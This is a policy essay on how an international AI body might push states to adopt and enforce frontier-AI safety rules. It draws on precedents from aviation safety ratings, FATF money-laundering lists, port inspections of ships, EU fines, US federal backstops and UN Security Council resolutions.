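The most ambitious attempt to measure which treaties work is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022). According to Hoffman's article for Democracy Without Borders, the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties. It then pooled the estimates from the 82 better-quality studies in a meta-analysis.

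Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but treaties in other areas, such as human rights and the environment, mostly did not. Of the features negotiators can choose, only enforcement mechanisms showed the potential to improve results. Transparency mechanisms, which include public reporting, did not. This is probably the best evidence available on the question, and it is discouraging for a body that can only publish.

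But this doesn't show that adding fines to an AI treaty would make it work. Governments choose which treaties to enforce, and they may accept penalties mainly where they already intend to comply, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, rightly claim only that enforcement mechanisms "could" lead to more effective treaties. The 224 studies would also cover fewer than one in a thousand of the more than 250,000 treaties in existence, even if each study examined a different one.

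Publicity is also hard to distinguish from enforcement. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, an earlier plan for a review of this kind, lists "naming and shaming" as an enforcement mechanism alongside fines. A published grade for State B could arguably count as either.

The study also found that the treaties that worked seemed to do so by changing what governments saw as normal behaviour, rather than through slower legal processes. This is more favourable to publicity, because peer review is supposed to work in much the same way. Overall, the study gives reason to doubt that transparency clauses are enough, but regulators may still gain something from reading each other's rules.

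### What assistance could add

Before the November summit in Bridgetown, the UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill cited a World Bank count of incident response teams, which handle emergencies such as cyberattacks. High-income countries have 500 and low-income countries have six, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The World Bank classes about 25 countries as low-income, so most of them must have none. Gill said many countries also lack the capacity to test models developed elsewhere.

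If one of these countries received a low published grade for incident reporting, its government would learn nothing new. A law requiring reports within 72 hours wouldn't help much either if there is nobody to read them.

Some help exists through a UN-supported network of 27 AI training and research centres across five regions, according to WAM (2026). Participants at Bridgetown also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, Xinhua reported. Chips would let a country run its own tests, though it would still need people who could design the tests and recognise a worrying result.

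Aviation offers a more complete model. Trager and colleagues describe how, after ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016 and found a significant safety concern, ICAO staff helped the government resolve it. Experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials on site, and France, Britain and Singapore hosted donated courses. The helpers knew from the finding what to work on. Kyrgyzstan may also have had a commercial reason to cooperate, because other governments can use such findings when deciding which airlines to admit.

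The IAIO would similarly lend experts to new regulators. It would also offer to monitor developers on a government's behalf, which would help a small country more because it may never have enough work for a full team of its own. Suppose ten countries each have one frontier developer that takes 12 specialists to supervise. Separately, they would have to hire 120 people, most of whom would be idle between major tests. A shared team of 40 might cover all ten, and could afford better protection for the developers' secrets than a new ministry with a small budget.

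Shared monitoring could also reassure the ten governments that none of them was undercutting the others, since the same people would apply the same tests everywhere.

Punishing violations would remain the government's job, so Trager and colleagues would count a state that used the monitoring service as fully compliant only if its own enforcement was credibly linked to the monitoring and dealt with developers' failures promptly. If the monitors catch a developer skipping a safety test and the national courts take three years to fine it, the state should not count as fully compliant.

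## Refusing to recognise weaker rules

Governments could penalise a state that fails a review by refusing to deal with it. This already happens in aviation, finance and shipping, the three fields from which Trager and colleagues borrowed much of the IAIO's design. In each field an international body writes the standard, but somebody else usually penalises the states that fall short of it.

| System | Who sets the standard | Who finds the failure | Who imposes the cost |
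|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation ratings | ICAO | The US aviation regulator | The US government, which limits the country's airlines |
| EU air safety list | Mainly ICAO | The European Commission, with expert advice | The EU, which bans airlines |
| ICAO's own red flags | ICAO | ICAO's auditors | Any government that chooses to act |
| FATF lists | FATF | FATF and its regional partners | Mostly private banks |
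| Port inspections | Mainly the International Maritime Organization | Inspectors in the port | The port state, which detains the ship |

An international body therefore doesn't need power over any state's economy to have an effect. But it may be unable to control the punishment, or to stop it once a state has reformed.

### How aviation regulators rate countries

In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) says it then began designing a programme to check whether foreign regulators, not individual airlines, followed ICAO's standards.

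According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, FAA assessors look at the same eight critical elements as ICAO's auditors, but cover only ICAO's standards on licensing personnel, operating aircraft and keeping them airworthy. They normally visit the country, though the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program Change* allows them to rely entirely on other reliable sources.

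The FAA rates a country Category 1 if it meets the standards and Category 2 if it doesn't. According to *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA)*, if consultations fail to fix the defects within a reasonable time, the FAA notifies the US Department of Transportation and recommends that it suspend or revoke the airlines' authority to operate. In practice, a Category 2 country's airlines can usually keep their existing flights to the United States, but they can't add new ones, and American airlines can't sell seats on those airlines' planes under a codeshare. These restrictions affect the country's careful airlines as well as its careless ones, and the IAIO would affect careful AI developers in the same way.

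Under the EU's air safety list, first published in 2006, the European Commission can ban a single airline or every airline that a weak regulator has certified. A ban is harsher than Category 2 because existing flights must stop. But the Commission can also take a good airline off the list while its home regulator is still weak. It banned all Indonesian airlines in July 2007, readmitted Garuda and three others two years later, and lifted the last bans in June 2018. Indonesia brought in a new aviation law in January 2009, but two fatal airline crashes in early 2007 had also given it reasons of its own to act.

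### Mexico and Thailand

| | Mexico, FAA rating | Thailand, ICAO red flag | Thailand, FAA rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public finding | 25 May 2021 | 18 June 2015 | 1 December 2015 |
| Main legal change | Amendments to the Civil Aviation Law and the Airports Law, published 3 May 2023 | Emergency decree creating a new regulator, in force 1 October 2015 | The same decree, and a 2019 amendment to the Air Navigation Act |
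| Restoration | 14 September 2023 | 6 October 2017 | April 2025 |
| Time taken | 2 years 4 months | 2 years 4 months | 9 years 5 months |

The downgrade stopped Mexican airlines from adding flights to the United States, their largest foreign market, while their American competitors could keep growing. Mexican officials presented the 2023 amendments, which strengthened the national aviation agency's powers, as necessary to recover Category 1. The FAA sent experts to help the agency fix its defects. Mexico's Congress dropped the president's plan to let foreign airlines fly domestic routes, but it used the same package to allow a state-run airline, which the FAA had not asked for.

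The FAA had previously downgraded Mexico in July 2010 and restored its rating four months later, in December. The restored rating lasted about ten years. The risk of another downgrade gives a government some reason to maintain its reforms, but it evidently did not keep Mexico's oversight up to standard.

ICAO's auditors found in January 2015 that Thailand's regulator was not checking airlines properly before certifying them. That spring, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, without an order from ICAO and before it had published its red flag.

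Thailand's military government could act quickly. It used an emergency decree to replace the old aviation department with a regulator outside the ordinary civil service, which could hire inspectors more easily. The new regulator re-examined the airlines that flew abroad, with help from British experts. On 1 September 2017 it suspended the international flights of those that had not yet passed, and ICAO removed the red flag five weeks later.

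Thailand's FAA rating took four times as long to recover. Thai Airways had ended its last route to the United States in October 2015, just before the downgrade, so Thai airlines had little to lose from Category 2. Japan and South Korea were much more important to them. A Thai minister choosing what to fix first would therefore have had good reason to start with ICAO's complaint. This is probably not the whole explanation, since the FAA made its own assessment and the pandemic caused delays.

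### How banks turn a list into a penalty

FATF's standards are not legally binding, and most countries that have agreed to follow them aren't FATF members. A country with enough failing marks gets time to improve, usually a year. If it makes too little progress, FATF names it in public.

Most of these countries go on the "grey list". FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) describes them as working with FATF and committed to fixing their defects. The "black list" is for more serious cases, and FATF can ask its members to take countermeasures against countries on it. The political scientist Julia Morse said in a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center that FATF had done so only against Iran and North Korea.

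The grey list matters, even though it imposes no restrictions on payments, because governments require banks to check risky customers more closely and fine banks that don't. Standard Chartered, for example, paid $1.1 billion over money laundering and sanctions failures. Banks need some way to decide which customers are risky, and a customer's country is easy to put into a formula.

Suppose a large international bank earns €50,000 a year from handling foreign payments for a small bank in a grey-listed country. If listing raises the annual cost of checking those payments from €20,000 to €80,000, the large bank loses €30,000 a year on the account. It may close the account even if it doesn't suspect the small bank of wrongdoing. Sending money abroad then becomes slower or more expensive for the small bank's customers.

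Banks in listed countries therefore ask their own governments for stricter regulation, which Morse notes is unusual. In the Philippines, firms that handle remittances, the money workers abroad send home, also pushed for change. The country passed a law against terrorist financing in June 2012, while it was on the list.

### What listing did to terrorist-financing laws

Morse compared how quickly countries adopted a strong law making it a crime to finance terrorism, depending on whether FATF had ever listed them. In 2009, before the current lists began, about 20% of the never-listed countries had such a law, and none of the countries that were later listed did. Over 60 months, the probability of adopting one was about 25% for an unlisted country and almost 100% for a listed one. Germany and Brazil, which FATF didn't list, were slower to adopt one than many listed countries.

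Morse also said that listed countries were eight times more likely to adopt a strong law. This probably refers to the rate at which countries without a law adopt one, which is what this type of analysis usually estimates. That would explain why the multiple is higher than in the other figures, where 100% is only four times 25%. If 75% of unlisted countries still have no law after 60 months, an adoption rate eight times as high would leave 0.75⁸, or about 10%, of listed countries without one. About 90% would therefore have one, which is fairly close to Morse's figure of 100%.

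*Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) argues that lists work this way when the body is a credible judge of policy and the countries compete for market resources. Countries where cross-border banking mattered most complied fastest. This supports the explanation based on banks, because if a list worked only through embarrassment, its effect should not depend so much on a country's banking ties.

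### How much money listed countries lose

The International Monetary Fund working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimates that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. These inflows include foreign investment in companies, purchases of shares and bonds, and bank loans.

A newer estimate is much smaller. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) found that banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, mainly in emerging and developing economies. For a country with a yearly GDP of $100 billion, this is $325 million to $650 million per quarter, or $1.3 billion to $2.6 billion if the fall lasted a year. Kida and Paetzold's estimate would be $7.6 billion.

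Part of the difference comes from what the researchers measured. Investors can anticipate a bad evaluation and withdraw their money before FATF publishes the list. Lagarda and Verastegui tried to isolate the effect of the formal listing, partly by comparing flows just before and just after publication, so their figure excludes money that left earlier.

Other measures also suggest a moderate loss. Lagarda and Verastegui cite a study by Collin and colleagues of bank payment messages, in which listed countries received 7% to 10% fewer payments but did not consistently send fewer. *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi, 2024) compared each blacklisted country with a weighted mix of similar countries that FATF had not blacklisted, and found that blacklisting significantly reduced GDP per person in some countries.

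The estimated effect of being on FATF's list can depend on which countries are included. Morse's estimate that listing cut international bank lending by about 14% used only ten listed countries, because data on the others were incomplete. In a simpler comparison of all 47 listed countries with 88 unlisted ones, the fall is only 2% to 3%, which is too small to distinguish from no effect. Banks may rely less on FATF's list than governments think, since they also buy detailed information about individual customers.

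A government may change its law because it expects a loss, even if the loss would have been small. According to *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024), businesses have used the threat of economic harm to press governments to comply, and governments have used it to weaken opposition to new laws. A finance minister who already wants a reform can tell parliament that the country's banks are in danger. This might stop working if parliaments learned that the danger was exaggerated, so a body that depends on fear of economic harm needs at least a few visible cases where the harm was real.

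### New laws, old habits

The Philippines returned to the grey list in June 2021, nine years after passing its law. Turkey passed a law on terrorist financing in February 2013, under FATF pressure, and was back on the list in October 2021. By then FATF had added its marks for effectiveness, so the relistings partly reflect a change in the test. Still, both governments had found it easier to pass a law than to enforce it, which is consistent with FATF's marks for other countries.

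Morse said that terrorist attacks become fewer and less deadly after countries adopt strong laws, but that this may be because worried governments do several things at once. The data on money laundering isn't good enough to tell whether such laws reduce it. Lagarda and Verastegui likewise caution that their results concern financial pressure, not crime. They cite Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance and damage their economies.

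Poor countries can suffer even if their governments do what FATF wants. Morse described Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks and now have only one, which can charge more. For a while no international bank would serve Vanuatu or Nauru. Tighter banking rules have several causes besides FATF's lists, so the lists don't deserve all the blame.

Trade suffers as well. *International Institutions and Spillover Effects* points out that about a third of trade depends on bank financing, and that efforts to reduce financial risk and fight illicit finance have shrunk the global banking network. An exporter of fish or coffee who has never laundered money could lose a customer because no bank will finance the shipment.

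FATF changed its listing criteria in October 2024 partly to reduce this harm. It now prioritises its own members, high-income countries and countries with financial sectors above $10 billion for review. It doesn't normally prioritise the least developed countries, and those it does review get two years instead of one to improve before being listed. An AI body could copy this rule fairly easily, but it would have to watch for a small, poor state that hosts a very large data centre.

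### Ships that can change flags

Shipping is a less clear example of successful pressure. Every ship has a flag state, the country that registers and inspects it and applies the rules of the International Maritime Organization (IMO). Some countries run open registries, which accept foreign-owned ships. The three largest, Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, register more than 40% of the world's tonnage. Some of the largest open registries have good safety records, but a small country can also earn fees by registering old ships with few checks.

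Since 2016, the IMO has audited all its members on a cycle of about seven years. Auditors check whether a state has put the IMO's treaties into its own law and carries out its duties, and the state then prepares a plan to correct any failures. The IMO can't fine the state or close its registry. It shares the lessons in summaries that don't name the states, so a shipowner or a journalist can't use them to identify the worst flag states.

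Ports put much more pressure on ships. Inspectors can board a foreign ship, check its certificates and equipment, and keep it in port until the owner repairs dangerous defects. Under several of the IMO's main treaties, ports may not treat a ship more leniently because its flag state never signed them. This works rather like a backstop rule, since the ship has to meet the standard even if its flag state's law is weak.

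Ports in Europe and Canada cooperate under an agreement called the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, which publishes white, grey and black lists of flags. Under its long-used formula, 7% of inspections ending in a detention counts as normal. With N inspections over three years, a flag goes on the black list if its detentions exceed:

0.07N + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × N)

The square root keeps a few unlucky inspections from putting a small registry on the blacklist. A flag with 1,000 inspections is blacklisted at 84 detentions, or 8.4%, while one with 60 is blacklisted at eight, or 13.3%. A flag with fewer than 30 inspections doesn't appear on any of the lists.

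Ships with a blacklisted flag face more frequent inspections, and ports can ban them after repeated detentions. This gives shipowners a reason to prefer a better flag, and gives registries that want those owners a reason to improve. But lax registries have survived several decades of these inspections, because some owners choose a flag for other reasons.

Say a registry earns $3 million a year from 300 ships that each pay $10,000. Proper oversight would cost $1.5 million a year and drive away half the ships, so the remaining fees would only cover the cost of oversight. When a port detains a ship, the owner loses money for every day it can't sail, but the registry has already collected its fee. The registry loses income only if owners leave, and those who chose it for its lax inspections are unlikely to move to a stricter flag.

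Owners can also avoid strict ports. An old tanker that no longer calls at Rotterdam can carry oil between countries that inspect less. Many ships in the "shadow fleet" carrying Russian oil do this. If a registry closes, owners can apply to another. Cambodia stopped registering foreign ships in 2016 after years of poor inspection results, but the ships' owners could still apply to countries such as Togo or Sierra Leone.

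The law of the sea makes it difficult to refuse to recognise a ship's flag. It requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, but the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea decided in 1999 that other states can't use the lack of such a link to challenge the validity of a ship's registration. A 1986 UN treaty defined the link more strictly, but it never entered into force because too few states joined. Ports can therefore reject a particular ship, but they generally have to accept that Togo or Panama may register ships.

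Pressure worked better on the training of ships' officers. European inspectors found defects in Philippine maritime training from 2006 onwards, and the European Commission warned that it might stop recognising the country's certificates. In 2014 the Philippines passed Republic Act 10635, which put one agency in charge of meeting the international training standards. The Commission decided in March 2023 to keep recognising the certificates, which about 50,000 Filipino officers on EU-flagged ships relied on.

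Officers can't change the country that certifies them as easily as shipowners can change a ship's flag, so Philippine officials couldn't expect the problem to go away. But the dispute lasted 17 years. European shipowners also needed the officers, which must have made the Commission's threat less credible.

### When refusal changed the law

When other states or banks refuse to deal with a state, the penalty P in the earlier model of regulatory competition depends on what its government could get back by reforming:

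P = r(1 − a)L

Here L is what the state would lose each year if it could replace none of the loss elsewhere, a is the share it can replace, and r is the share of the remaining loss that ends after reform. If L is €400 million, a is 25% and r is 55%, then P is €165 million.

Mexico had a lot to lose if the United States refused to recognise its safety rules, because its airlines depended on the American market. Thailand had a lot to lose on flights to Japan and South Korea but almost nothing on flights to the United States. Lax ship registries are hard to pressure this way mostly because their customers can trade elsewhere.

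Lagarda and Verastegui found that flows recovered by only 40% to 70% when FATF took a country off the grey list, probably because banks that have closed accounts don't rush to reopen them. A state that reforms before FATF lists it avoids the whole €300 million loss, but one that reforms afterwards might recover only €165 million, so the threat of listing may give states more reason to reform than the listing itself. Morse similarly noted that companies were reluctant to return to Iran after governments had lifted sanctions. A body that relies on private firms to punish states can't promise that the firms will return once those states reform.

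Officials also need to know what to change. FATF's first list in 2010 described the specific problems that Greece and Indonesia had to address before they could leave it. A minister can turn a description like that into a bill, and once the bill passes, the body can't easily claim that it wanted something else.

This can go wrong, as it did in 2019 when the European Commission proposed its own money-laundering list of 23 jurisdictions, including Saudi Arabia and four US territories. All the EU governments rejected it, complaining that the process had not been transparent and had not given the listed countries a proper chance to respond. The United States and Saudi Arabia had also objected. FATF's process, which a Lawfare review of Morse's book calls technocratic, gives countries less to complain about. But EU governments might have rejected the list even after a better process, because the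 United States opposed it.

FATF has never put the United States on the grey list. In 2016 it rated the country non-compliant with FATF rules on identifying the real owners of companies. Congress passed a law to fix this in January 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their owners. An AI body that used its list only against small states would have the same trouble getting large ones to meet its standards.

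### Would these states have reformed anyway?

Comparing grey-listed countries with unlisted ones may overstate the effect of listing. FATF chooses countries that have weak laws and therefore more room to improve. Their governments have also promised reform by the time FATF lists them, and some may have been about to act anyway.

This probably doesn't explain all of Morse's result. The gap between listed and unlisted countries was about 75 percentage points. If half of the listed countries would have passed a strong law within 60 months without pressure, the gap due to listing would still be about 50 points. This could explain the whole gap only if nearly all of the listed countries had been about to legislate anyway. None had done so by 2009, eight years after the 11 September attacks made terrorist financing a worldwide concern.

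Selection can also hide some of the effect. A government that passes a law during its year of grace never appears on the list, so researchers count it as having reformed without being listed, even though the threat of listing may have been the reason. With enough of these governments, a study could find that listing had very little effect even where the threat of it prompted many reforms.

The timing of particular laws gives some evidence of whether outside pressure prompted them. Mexico created its current aviation agency in 2019, before the downgrade, so it was already reorganising its oversight when the FAA's assessors arrived. The evidence is clearer for Turkey, which had spent years on the grey list without passing an adequate law on terrorist financing. FATF warned that it would suspend Turkey's membership on 22 February 2013 unless it had such a law, and Turkey published one on 16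 February.

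## Ordering a government to adopt stricter rules

FATF could threaten Turkey with suspension, but it had no authority to write Turkish law or to make parliament pass it. Most bodies that do have this kind of authority belong to unions and federations, whose members have already given up some control over their laws. Among independent states, the clearest example is the UN Security Council, which in 2004 ordered all countries to pass laws against the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

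### Fines in the European Union

The European Commission can take a member state to the EU's Court of Justice for breaking EU law. Under Article 258 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, it first sends the government a formal letter and then a reasoned opinion with a deadline. If the government misses the deadline, the Commission can sue. (Article 259 lets one member state sue another, but governments rarely do.)

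A state that loses must comply under Article 260, but it usually pays nothing at this stage. To get a fine, the Commission normally has to win a second case by showing that the state ignored the first ruling. It can ask for a fine straight away if a government has failed to report how it put a directive, a type of EU law that members must write into their own law, into effect. The Commission works out the daily penalty it will propose like this:

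daily penalty = flat rate × seriousness × duration × ability to pay

With a flat rate of €3,000, a seriousness of 10 out of 20, a duration factor of 2 out of 3 and an ability-to-pay factor of 1, the proposed penalty would be €60,000 a day, though the Court can choose a different amount.

Greece was the first country to pay a penalty under this procedure. The Court ruled against it in 1992 over a waste dump in Crete, and in July 2000 ordered it to pay €20,000 a day until it complied. Greece paid until 2001. The penalty seems to have worked, but it came eight years after the first ruling.

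It has worked less well on Hungary, which lost a case about its treatment of asylum seekers in December 2020. In June 2024 the Court ordered it to pay €200 million, plus €1 million for each further day of delay, which comes to €565 million in the first year. The government refused to pay, so the Commission deducted the money from Hungary's EU funds. A year later Hungary still had not complied. An international AI body couldn't easily collect fines even this way, because it would probably pay its members little or nothing to deduct them from.

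The EU needs these penalties less for frontier AI because its rules for general-purpose models are in a regulation, which applies in every member state without national legislation. If France repealed its own AI laws, a developer in Paris would have the same duties under the EU rules, and the Commission could still fine the developer. If the EU had used a directive, developers in a state that didn't implement it might have escaped those duties, because the Court has held that a directive can't by itself impose duties on private firms.

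### A federal plan when the state's plan fails

The US Supreme Court held in *New York v. United States* (1992), a case about radioactive waste, that the federal government can't order a state to legislate. But Congress can let states choose between regulating to a federal standard and leaving the job to federal regulators.

The Clean Air Act uses this approach. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits for pollutants in outdoor air, and each state writes a plan to meet them. If the EPA rejects a required plan for an area that exceeds the limits, or finds that the state hasn't sent one, the state has a fixed time to fix the plan or submit one.

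| Time since the EPA's finding | What happens if the state has not corrected the problem |
|---|---|
| 18 months | Anyone building or expanding a major source of pollution in the area must arrange for others to cut two tonnes for every tonne added |
| 24 months | The state loses most federal highway funding for the area |
| 24 months | The EPA reaches its deadline for issuing a federal plan |

The federal plan is a backstop rule. It applies directly to factories and power stations, so the state legislature can't block it by refusing to vote.

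Texas shows how a federal backstop can lead a state to change its own rules. In 2010 Texas refused to add greenhouse gases to its permits for large new industrial plants, so the EPA took over that part of the permitting. Companies then needed one permit from Texas and another from the EPA, and they complained about the delays. In 2013 the Texas legislature told the state's agency to issue the greenhouse gas permits, and in 2014 the EPA approved the change and returned the permitting to Texas.

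In the earlier model of regulatory competition, a government loosens its rules to gain G in investment and tax revenue. If firms have to meet the federal rule anyway, G falls to almost nothing and the state decides only who enforces the rule. Texas preferred to have its own officials enforce it. Binding firms directly has an advantage over the EU's fines, which must exceed whatever the state gains by refusing.

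But a backstop reduces G only to the extent that someone enforces it. If federal inspectors reach 60% of firms, the state can still offer weak supervision to the other 40%. Courts can also suspend the backstop. In 2023 the EPA rejected all or part of 21 states' plans for smog that drifts into neighbouring states, and issued a federal plan. The Supreme Court suspended that plan in June 2024 while the states' lawsuits continued.

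Congress could do something similar for AI by setting federal minimum standards, as Lori Trahan's outline for the FRONTIER Act proposes. Developers in states with no frontier AI law would then have to meet those standards.

### The attempt to revoke Arizona's approval

US workplace safety law also has a backstop. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator, enforces its own standards unless a state runs a programme at least as effective. Twenty-one states and Puerto Rico run programmes that cover private employers, and the federal government pays up to half the cost. According to OSHA's *Arizona State Plan for Occupational Safety and Health* (2022), Arizona got final approval for its programme in June 1985. After final approval, OSHA generally leaves inspections of private workplaces to the state.

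The first serious dispute was over fall protection for house builders. Federal rules generally require guardrails, harnesses or similar protection at heights of 6 feet or more, but Arizona passed a law that generally required them only from 15 feet. OSHA proposed to reject the state's rule in August 2014 and rejected it in early 2015. Arizona's legislature had already provided that the rule would lapse if OSHA rejected it, so the 6-foot limit returned without another vote. OSHA ended its reconsideration of the state's approval in July 2019, according to OSHA's *Arizona State Plan for Occupational Safety and Health* (2019).

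Less than three years later, on 21 April 2022, OSHA proposed to revoke the approval. It accused Arizona of failing over almost a decade to adopt adequate maximum fines, safety standards, national inspection campaigns and an emergency COVID-19 rule for health care, according to Insurance Journal's *Department of Labor Withdrawing Proposal to Revoke Approval of Arizona's OSHA Plan* (2023). Revocation would have let federal inspectors enforce federal standards in Arizona again, without abolishing the state's programme.

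Within months, Arizona adopted three overdue federal rules, including protection against beryllium, a toxic metal, according to ENR's *OSHA Withdraws Effort to Revoke Arizona Job Safety Plan*. It also told OSHA that it had taken significant steps to deal with the other complaints. OSHA postponed its public hearing, allowed another 60 days for comments and withdrew the proposal on 15 February 2023, just under ten months after publishing it.

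Given Arizona's long delay, the timing makes it likely that the threat prompted the state to act. OSHA never had to send in its inspectors. But Arizona's enforcement may have been weakening at the same time. According to Safety+Health's *OSHA says it won't revoke Arizona's State Plan status*, OSHA ended the case despite public reports that Arizona was carrying out fewer inspections, because its 2022 notice hadn't raised that issue. It promised to work on the problem with the state instead. It is fair to tell a government at the start what it has to fix, but an AI body should be able to open a second case if inspections fall sharply during the first.

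### Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council can order countries to pass laws, although there is no world government to send inspectors to those that fail to regulate. The Council did this in Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously on 28 April 2004. Investigators had recently exposed a network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, which sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Existing treaties dealt mainly with governments, and many countries lacked adequate laws against private traffickers.

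The Council first stated that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons threatened international peace, the finding required by Article 39 of the UN Charter. It then acted under Chapter VII, which allows binding measures. Article 25 requires UN members to carry out the Council's decisions, so even a country with no interest in such weapons and no seat on the Council had to pass laws on them.

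These laws must stop non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, from making, acquiring or using the weapons. Countries must also account for dangerous materials, protect them physically and control their export. The resolution requires "appropriate effective" laws but sets no minimum prison sentence or number of inspectors.

A committee of the Council's 15 members tracks each country's implementation in a large table called a matrix. One cell might record whether the country's law bans the acquisition of biological weapons, and another whether it sets a penalty. Experts fill in the cells from the government's reports and public sources, cite the relevant laws and send the table to the government for comment. The committee says the matrices are meant to help countries carry out the resolution, not to measure compliance.

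By April 2006, two years after the resolution, 62 of the UN's 191 members still had not sent a first report. Most have since done so, and many have passed new laws. The committee's 2016 review found progress but also large gaps, for example in controls on biological materials. Countries would have passed some of the new laws anyway, because they had similar duties under the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons.

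The Council has not imposed sanctions on any country merely for lacking the laws that Resolution 1540 requires. The committee offers to match governments that need help with others that can provide it, which suits a small state with few government lawyers. A government that didn't want to legislate would still be legally required to, but might never be penalized for refusing.

### Forced labour and nuclear breaches

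If a member of the International Labour Organization (ILO) ignores the findings of an official inquiry, Article 33 of the ILO constitution lets the Governing Body recommend whatever action it considers "wise and expedient" to secure compliance. The members' annual conference then votes on the recommendation. This power depends on the state's earlier consent, which it gave by joining the ILO and, normally, by ratifying the labour treaty it is accused of breaking.

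The ILO first used Article 33 in 2000, against Myanmar. In 1998, an inquiry had found widespread forced labour there and told the military government to change two colonial-era laws that allowed it. The ILO's conference asked governments, employers and unions to review their dealings with Myanmar to make sure they were not supporting forced labour. Members could decide for themselves how to do this, so the pressure was weaker than a compulsory embargo.

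Myanmar accepted an ILO liaison officer in 2002 and a system for handling complaints in 2007. It replaced the two laws in 2012, during a wider political opening, and the ILO lifted its remaining measures the next year. Western sanctions and changes in the army's leadership probably mattered too. After the army took power again in 2021, another inquiry found serious violations, and in June 2025 the conference invoked Article 33 against Myanmar a second time.

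States that have agreed to International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards must declare their nuclear material and let inspectors check it. If the agency's Board of Governors finds that a state has broken its agreement, Article XII of the IAEA's statute provides for the Board to report the breach to the Security Council, a stronger body.

The result then depends on the Council. The Board referred Iran in February 2006, and by December the Council had imposed sanctions. It referred Syria in 2011 over a suspected reactor that Syria had not declared, but Russia and China opposed action and the Council did nothing. An AI body could find it just as hard to get the Council to act against a lagging state with an ally among the permanent members.

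### What the Security Council could order on AI

Resolution 1540 already covers a small part of AI safety. Countries must ban people from helping terrorists make biological weapons, and this duty applies even if the help comes from a chatbot. But the resolution doesn't require anyone to test an AI model before releasing it.

The Council could add that duty in a similar resolution if it found that dangerous AI systems threatened international peace. It could also single out one country. If State C became a haven for developers who refuse safety tests, the Council could order C to license them and, under Article 41, forbid all UN members to sell C chips until it did. A country like State D, which would rather keep trading, would have to join the ban.

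The Security Council might be able to impose stricter rules on a haven that no permanent member protects, but the United States and China could each veto an order against themselves. Article 27 of the UN Charter requires at least nine votes out of 15 and no vote against from any of the five permanent members. A country involved in a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when it orders measures under Chapter VII. The United States could therefore block an order to regulate its developers even if the other 14 members voted for it.

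The permanent members would probably also protect themselves when writing a general resolution. They could easily accept Resolution 1540 because it targets non-state actors and doesn't restrict their own nuclear weapons. Targeting non-state actors wouldn't protect them in the same way on AI, because the actors that need restraining include their own leading companies.

The Council has discussed AI since 2023 but has not come close to ordering a government to adopt stricter rules. ABC Color's *El Consejo de Seguridad debatirá hoy las amenazas de la IA* (2026) listed four questions for the meeting that France called on 23 September: what risks AI poses to peace, how governments and others should respond, which diplomatic measures could contain the threat, and how to evaluate models as fast as they develop. France could hold the meeting without every permanent member's agreement because vetoes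 do not apply to procedural decisions.

RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* reported that the meeting produced no international agreement and no common limit on the pace of development. The permanent members' positions were far apart. British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband wanted a single set of global standards and promised to pursue it when Britain leads the G20 in 2027, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reported that Russia said states should decide on their own controls. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, said that bodies like the Council should share good practice and help countries build their own capacity.

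Many Security Council members worried about interfering with the work of other UN agencies, according to IPS Journal. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* argues that the Council has not worked out when AI would count as a threat to peace under Article 39 of the UN Charter. It adds that even a permanent committee on AI would need more consensus among the five permanent members than there is now. It recommends starting with regular briefings and better use of existing committees.

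Secretary-General Guterres kept pressing after the meeting, asking governments at Bridgetown to have his risk framework ready within a year, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Council that effective cooperation meant agreeing on common baselines for frontier systems, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported. A binding order might eventually require states to meet such a baseline, but nobody has yet drafted one that the United States would accept.

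### Could a treaty bind developers directly?

A treaty could contain its own backstop, but most treaties create duties only for governments. Whether a treaty also becomes law for people and companies depends on each country's constitution. British courts generally need an act of Parliament first. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court refused to enforce an international court's ruling on Mexican prisoners because Congress had not made it part of domestic law. US ratification of a treaty would also need the support of two thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all 100 voted.

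A treaty body can sometimes deal directly with companies. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the International Seabed Authority signs contracts with firms to explore or mine the deep seabed beyond national waters, and it can fine them for serious breaches. The United States never joined the convention, and in 2025 The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied to the US government for permission to mine in that area under American law instead.

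An AI body would have less leverage than the seabed authority. The seabed firms want minerals that lie outside every country's territory, so it makes some sense for them to ask an international authority for a permit. AI developers train models in data centres on national territory, usually with their own money and chips. They would have little reason to sign a contract with an international body unless governments required it or made access to chips conditional on it.

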